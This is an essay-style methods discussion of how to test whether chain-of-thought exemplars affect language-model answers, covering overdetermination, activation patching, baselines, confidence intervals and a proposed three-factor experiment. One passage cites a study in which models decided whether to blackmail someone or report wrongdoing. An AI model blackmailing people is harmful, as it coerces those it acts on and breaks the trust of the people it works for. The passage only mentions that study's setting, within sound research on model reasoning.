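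A language model that knows school arithmetic has a backup of this kind. It might follow the method in its exemplars when the method is valid and use its own when it isn't. Replacing valid exemplars with invalid ones would then barely change accuracy, even though the model had been using the valid ones. This matters a lot for explaining what exemplars do, but not for finding a prompt that works.

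Cheng and colleagues' results may reflect overdetermination, since all their prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning. If exemplars and the instruction can each trigger reasoning on their own, adding exemplars to the instruction will seem useless, and the content of those exemplars will seem not to matter.

Mueller's main suggestion is to add a suspected cause where it is missing as well as remove it where it is present. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's GSM8K results for PaLM 62B allow a rough version of this, if standard prompting counts as having neither words nor equations:

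| | No words | Words |
|---|---|---|
| No equations | 10.1% | 21.5% |
| Equations | 10.0% | 27.4% |

Removing the equations from a full rationale lowers the score by 5.9 points, but adding them to a standard prompt doesn't raise it. The equations therefore help only when there are words around them, and an experiment that only added equations would have missed their contribution. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the exemplars without words pack the whole calculation into one equation. If two components provided the same benefit, adding either one would help, and removing either one would do little.

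Mueller also warns against assuming that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, exemplars may determine which steps a model writes, and those steps may determine its answer, even though the model would have reached the same answer by other steps without the exemplars. Experiments that test each causal link separately therefore don't settle whether exemplars improve the answer.

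Mueller was writing about components inside networks, not prompts. He notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes inside a network usually add up rather than fully replace each other. Preemption is better documented, as the experiments below show.

### Equal scores by different routes

Two prompts can produce the same accuracy for different reasons. Codex scored 33.3% on GSM8K when Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh removed the equations from its exemplars and 33.0% when they shuffled the words within each sentence, although the two changes damaged different parts of the rationale.

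The same problem arises with a single question. In an example from Jia and Mu, a step says that someone with 5 apples buys 3 more, and they change the 3 to 7. A model that bypasses the mistake and one that corrects it both end with 8 apples, but only the correction shows any sign that the model used the altered step.

Comparing which questions the model gets right with each prompt can reveal effects that an overall score can't show. For the sports task, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh counted Google results for the activity in each question. The activities averaged 68,000 results in questions the model answered correctly only with full rationales, and about 3.6 million in those it answered correctly only with a stripped-down rationale ("Both are part of the same sport"). This suggests that full rationales help the model recall obscure facts, although a few very common phrases could dominate such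 averages.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also found that PaLM 62B's attention to the exemplars was nearly identical whether they contained numbers or Greek letters. They took this as a sign that the model presumably used a similar mechanism in both cases. This is weak evidence, because attention shows which tokens a model draws on but not what it does with them. The researchers' attention maps also average over the 32 heads in each layer, and individual heads can do different things. In their analysis, one head in layer 45 attended to words about the past and another to words about the future. The average could stay the same even if the heads swapped roles. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether attention explains a model's behaviour.

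### Interventions inside the model

Activation patching is a more direct test. In Mueller's example, a model completes "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". The experimenter saves the activity of one component while the model processes the plural version, then inserts it while the model processes the singular one. If "are" becomes more likely, the component affects the choice of verb. Researchers could similarly copy activity from a run with valid exemplars into a run with invalid ones and look for components that restore the lost accuracy.

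But these methods have the same weaknesses as altered prompts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but imperfect and noisy compensation for single attention heads. Side effects are also common. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, disabling selected heads sometimes made the model keep writing without reaching "The answer is", which lowers accuracy even if the heads had nothing to do with the reasoning.

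Research on model internals has better controls. A model uses some features both when it answers directly and when it reasons in writing. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tests whether these shared features affect the model's answer by removing them. For comparison, it also removes the same number of random features, and other features whose total effect on the model's activity is equally large. Experiments on exemplars rarely include a comparable control, such as an equally drastic rewrite of a part of the exemplar that shouldn't matter.

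### Which baseline

How well the inverted sports rationales appear to work depends on the baseline. PaLM 62B scored 68.26% with them, which is 73% of its accuracy with intact rationales. But it scored 71.08% with standard prompting, so the inverted rationales lowered accuracy by 2.82 points, a loss equal to 12% of the gain from intact rationales.

Measures of step quality make this harder to notice, because standard prompting produces no steps and so provides no baseline. Wang and colleagues measured how many of the necessary intermediate facts the model wrote down, and report that models kept over 90% of their score on this measure with invalid exemplars. But on Bamboogle, text-davinci-002 kept 81% of that score even with completely irrelevant exemplars, while it kept only 13% of the gain in its answer score.

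### What 125 questions can show

In Chia and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 40.8% on Bamboogle's 125 questions with ordinary chain of thought, which is 51 correct answers. The standard error of a proportion *p* from *n* questions is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.408 × 0.592 ÷ 125) ≈ 0.044

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 32% to 49%.

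Comparing two prompts on the same questions is more precise, because only the questions on which they disagree matter. If one prompt alone is right on *b* questions and the other alone on *c*, the difference is (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n* and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

Wang and colleagues give these counts for text-davinci-002 with valid and invalid exemplars:

| | Bamboogle | GSM8K |
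|---|---|---|
| Questions | 125 | 800 |
| Right only with valid exemplars | 14 | 134 |
| Right only with invalid exemplars | 6 | 62 |
| Loss from invalid exemplars (points) | 6.4 | 9.0 |
| 95% interval for the loss | −0.5 to 13.3 | 5.6 to 12.4 |
| Share of the gain kept, over that interval | 46% to 102% | 63% to 83% |

The last row treats the gain from valid exemplars as exact, so the true ranges are wider. The Bamboogle range is also approximate because its gain comes from a score that gives partial credit. Even so, the Bamboogle result is consistent both with invalid reasoning doing no harm and with it removing half the benefit.

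Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that this type of interval is usually too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred questions. An exact test avoids this problem. It gives a probability of about 12% for a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 if both prompts were equally good.

These calculations account only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. A different set of exemplars or a different way of making the reasoning invalid could also change the result. Cheng and colleagues report no standard deviations because their models always picked the most likely token, so a repeated run would give the same output. Their results could still differ with other exemplars or questions.

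### Familiar problems and unavailable models

If a model has trained on similar problems, altering the exemplars will tend to look harmless, as it did when Wang and colleagues tested Flan-PaLM. A model that had seen the test questions would be even less suitable for these experiments, because it might have memorized the answers. The developers of GPT-3 and PaLM didn't release the models' full training data, so outsiders can't easily check for such overlap.

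Wang and colleagues suggest using altered exemplars to estimate how much a model already knows about a task. This is reasonable, but we can't also use the same result to judge how much exemplars matter in general. If accuracy barely drops, the exemplars may be unimportant or the model may just know the task well.

Wang and colleagues also say that their method doesn't suit some of the tasks on which chain of thought helps most. One is joining the last letters of several words, where nearly every step has the form "The last letter of X is Y". Shuffling the wording of such steps changes nothing, and no step has to come before another. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh had a similar problem with sorting, where the rationales contain no text to alter. So the published results come mainly from tasks with varied wording and may not apply to more mechanical ones.

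The original experiments are also hard to repeat. Google never released PaLM's weights, and OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-002 and the Codex model. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh published their prompts and the outputs of both OpenAI models, so other researchers can reanalyse those outputs. But nobody outside the companies can use the same models to run controls that the original experiments left out.

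### Altering the steps instead

Some experiments avoid exemplars and change the steps that lead up to the answer. They have problems of their own, and the position of the answer is a major one. Garcia crossed correct and incorrect steps with correct and incorrect closing lines of the form "The answer is 24". Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy, in per cent, was:

| | Correct closing line | Wrong closing line |
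|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong steps | 95 | 2 |

The closing line mattered far more than the steps. Corrupting the last third of a solution lowered this model's score by 76 points when the closing line was included, but by only 4 when it was removed. The model was mostly copying the answer, but an experimenter who saw only the 76-point drop could easily have concluded that the last steps contain the crucial reasoning. The effect may be limited to small models. When correct steps ended in a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time, but Qwen2.5-32B did so only 1% of the time.

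Changing one step can also have too little effect to show how much that step matters. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models could still find the correct answer after researchers removed an important step, because the other steps contained enough information. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined models deciding whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from another model barely changed the decisions, and the model often ignored them or quickly wrote over them. Alternatives that the model generated at the same point had much larger effects. Arithmetic may be different, but the result suggests that experimenters should use steps the model would plausibly write.

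### A design with three factors

A better experiment would vary the exemplars, the task and the steps together. The exemplars would contain valid or invalid reasoning, and the task would be familiar or invented. The text between the question and the answer would be the model's own steps, correct steps from the experimenter, or filler of the same length. This gives 12 combinations.

The familiar and invented tasks should need the same arithmetic. For example, let the symbol ◇ mean "add the second number to the first twice", without telling the model:

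| | Familiar task | Invented task |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Ana has 4 stickers. She buys 2 packs of 3, then 2 packs of 5. How many does she have? | What is 4 ◇ 3 ◇ 5? |
| Valid rationale | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 | The same |
| Invalid rationale | 4 × 3 = 12, 12 + 5 + 3 = 20 | The same |

Both rationales have correct sums and the right answer, so they differ only in method. This avoids the mixture of errors that made Wang and colleagues' results hard to compare with Ye and colleagues'. The invalid rationales should also go wrong in different ways so that they don't teach a consistent alternative rule. Every invented question should briefly state that ◇ turns two numbers into one and that the model should work from left to right. This specifies the task, but only the exemplars show how to do it.

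The four views predict the following:

| Comparison | Format view | Task-comprehension view | Easier-steps view | Extra-computation view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task, model's own steps: valid or invalid exemplars | Little difference, because the form is the same | Little difference, because the question makes the task clear | Little difference, because the model can choose good steps itself | Little difference, because the outputs are about equally long |
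| Invented task, model's own steps: valid or invalid exemplars | Little difference, with low accuracy for both, because the form doesn't reveal the rule | Little difference, with low accuracy for both, because the description already conveys the task | Valid exemplars do much better, because they show small steps that the model can learn and repeat | Little difference if width matters. Valid exemplars do better if depth matters, because they lead to useful intermediate results |
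| Familiar task, valid exemplars: correct steps or filler | No clear prediction, because the view concerns what the model writes | No clear prediction, for the same reason | Correct steps do much better, because filler leaves the whole calculation as one prediction | About equal if width matters, because both add the same number of positions. Correct steps do better if depth matters, because only they carry results forward |

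Existing experiments with invalid reasoning haven't settled the question, in large part because most of them belong in the first row, where all four views predict roughly the same result. The second row is much more informative. If valid reasoning in the exemplars matters a lot for the invented task and little for the familiar one, then models can learn a method from exemplars but usually don't need to. Wang and colleagues' arithmetic results would then be compatible with Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld results.

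The second row doesn't separate the format view from the task-comprehension view, but leaving out the description of ◇ could. On the task-comprehension view, exemplars should then become more valuable, since they would be the only guide to what the question asks. The format view doesn't predict this. Separating easier steps from depth would also require comparing dependent calculations with independent ones.

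Most of these experiments rely on the assumption that exemplars affect answers only by changing which steps the model writes. Supplying the same correct steps after valid and invalid exemplars would test this. If valid exemplars still led to better answers, they must also affect answers in some other way. The supplied steps should come from the model's own earlier outputs and stop before the last calculation, so that the model can't copy the answer.

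The design also needs some checks. Standard prompting should do badly on the invented task; otherwise, the model may be working out the rule from the questions and answers alone. Accuracy should be high when the prompt states the rule; otherwise, a failure to learn the rule from exemplars may only mean that the model can't apply it. Kothapalli and colleagues' invented rules proved too hard for models without special training, which is why ◇ uses only addition. The rule should change with each set of exemplars, in case the training data contained a similar one, and the scoring should stay the same throughout to avoid the fault that Cheng and colleagues found.

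A program can generate as many of these questions as the experimenter wants. With 2,000 questions, and prompts that disagree as often as Wang and colleagues' did on GSM8K, the interval around a difference would be about two points either way. Repeating the experiment with several sets of exemplars would show how much the result depends on who wrote them. The model should have public weights so anyone who doubts the result can add another control.
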